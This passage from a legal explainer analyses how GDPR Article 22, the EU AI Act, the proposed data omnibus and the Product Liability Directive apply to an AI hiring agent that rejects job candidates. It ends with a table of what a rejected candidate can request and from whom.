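Both cases arose under the GDPR, but BEUC argues that the reasoning of *Dun & Bradstreet* carries over to Article 86, which uses similar words. No court has confirmed this yet. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, written shortly before the AI Act was adopted, it is unclear what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but the new right could still be useful.

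Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). It mainly adds cases where a recruiter uses the agent's score but really makes the decision. Such a decision isn't solely automated, so the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply, but Article 86 does. An employer can therefore avoid the restrictions in GDPR Article 22 by adding real human judgement, but it still has to explain the decision.

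### When a sign-off is too thin

In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, EU data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also tell organizations to record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved in the decision.

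In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

A recruiter who approves a rejection every 10.8 seconds would probably fail this test too, since nobody can consider a whole application in that time. An override rate of zero over several months would support the same conclusion. The employer would be in a better position if it had notes that refer to the content of the CV and if its reviewers had changed some decisions.

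Sampling creates a different problem. The two reviewers who read 200 of the 4,000 daily applications may well provide effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. But no person considers the other 3,800, so every rejection among them is solely automated under the GDPR. **The employer can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still need an exception from Article 22 for 95% of its applicants.**

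Consent is a weak basis for that exception, because few applicants feel free to refuse. The employer would probably argue instead that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. The 2018 guidelines give this argument some support, using the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to produce a shortlist. An authority could answer that nine reviewers spending 48 seconds on each CV could read all 4,000 applications. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether automation is "necessary" if the employer could hire seven more people instead.

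If the exception does apply, the employer needs people to handle the cases of candidates who contest their rejections. At 216 seconds per case, 190 such cases a day would take 11.4 of the two reviewers' 12 working hours and leave almost no time for the random sample.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For an employer with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €80 million, compared with a maximum of €60 million under the AI Act for losing its logs.

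### Whether the data omnibus has changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a package on data law, separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the change as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would defeat the argument about the nine reviewers.

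Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, have shifted their position on the changes to Article 22. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the changes, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, again contained a recital on the article and on when an automated decision is necessary for a contract.

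The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the two would have to negotiate. That date may slip. Parliament has paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organization Svenskt Näringsliv.

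The Commission's proposal could also weaken candidates' right of access. EDRi warned that it would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive or excessive. An employer might then treat a request as abusive because the candidate was preparing a lawsuit. Turki recalls in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

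The IAPP (2026) reported in June that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board could adopt joint guidelines by the end of the year on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

### Suing over defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive from 1985, which didn't mention software.

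Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is hard when the manufacturer holds all the technical evidence. The directive helps claimants in two ways.

Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, in which case a manufacturer can't comply by handing over unreadable logs.

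Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that are meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

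Under Recital 46, a product that lacks the logging functions required by law breaches safety requirements. Suppose an AI system opens a lift's doors between floors and a passenger falls. If the law required the system to record events and it could not, the passenger may not have to prove the defect. The manufacturer would then have to prove, without any record of what the system did, that it was safe.

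The directive is much less useful to a rejected candidate because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It largely excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The harms a hiring agent is most likely to cause are pure economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination, and Recital 24 states that these do not by themselves give rise to liability.

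A candidate who became clinically depressed after a rejection could try to claim compensation for that injury. They would have to convince a court that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that its mistake caused the illness. Most candidates would find both very difficult to prove.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have fitted the case better, because it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in ordinary damages claims, including claims for discrimination. The Commission put it forward in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

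Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and claimants need to check whether their country has done so. If a country misses the deadline, people can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts must then interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that contradicts it.

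### What candidate 2,317 can ask for

The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, as they will when the agent rejects the candidate in February 2028.

| What the candidate wants | From whom | Legal basis | Records that would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that an AI system was involved | Employer | AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice to applicants |
| A copy of their data, including the score | Employer | GDPR, Article 15 | CV, score and stated reason |
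| The reasons for the rejection | Employer | GDPR, Article 15, if no person really decided; otherwise AI Act, Article 86 | Log entry, criteria, cut-off, review notes and a repeat run |
| A new look by a person | Employer | GDPR, Article 22(3), if the employer relies on contract or consent | The reviewer's notes and decision |
| Test results and error rates | Nobody directly | None; the authority can obtain them after a complaint under Article 85 | Technical documentation |
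| Compensation for the lost job | Employer | Discrimination law or GDPR, Article 82 | All of the above, plus rejection rates by group |
| Compensation for an injury | Software firm | Product Liability Directive | Design files, test reports and logs |

The software firm owes the candidate very little directly. If it processes applications only for the employer, the candidate has to send requests to the employer, and the firm must help the employer answer them. If the firm also uses the applications for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it must answer access requests about that use itself.

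Candidates should ask early, because the employer may delete the log entry after six months.

None of these rights entitles the candidate to the job or to the name of the person who let the agent send rejections, though the name could still be disclosed in court. If the candidate sues for discrimination and presents facts that suggest it, such as a much higher rejection rate for women, EU equality law requires the employer to prove that it did not discriminate. The employer will then want to show who chose the criteria and why.

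An employer that refuses to explain anything also takes a risk. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a German company had twice rejected a woman without an interview, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court may consider a complete refusal to provide information when deciding whether there are grounds to presume discrimination.
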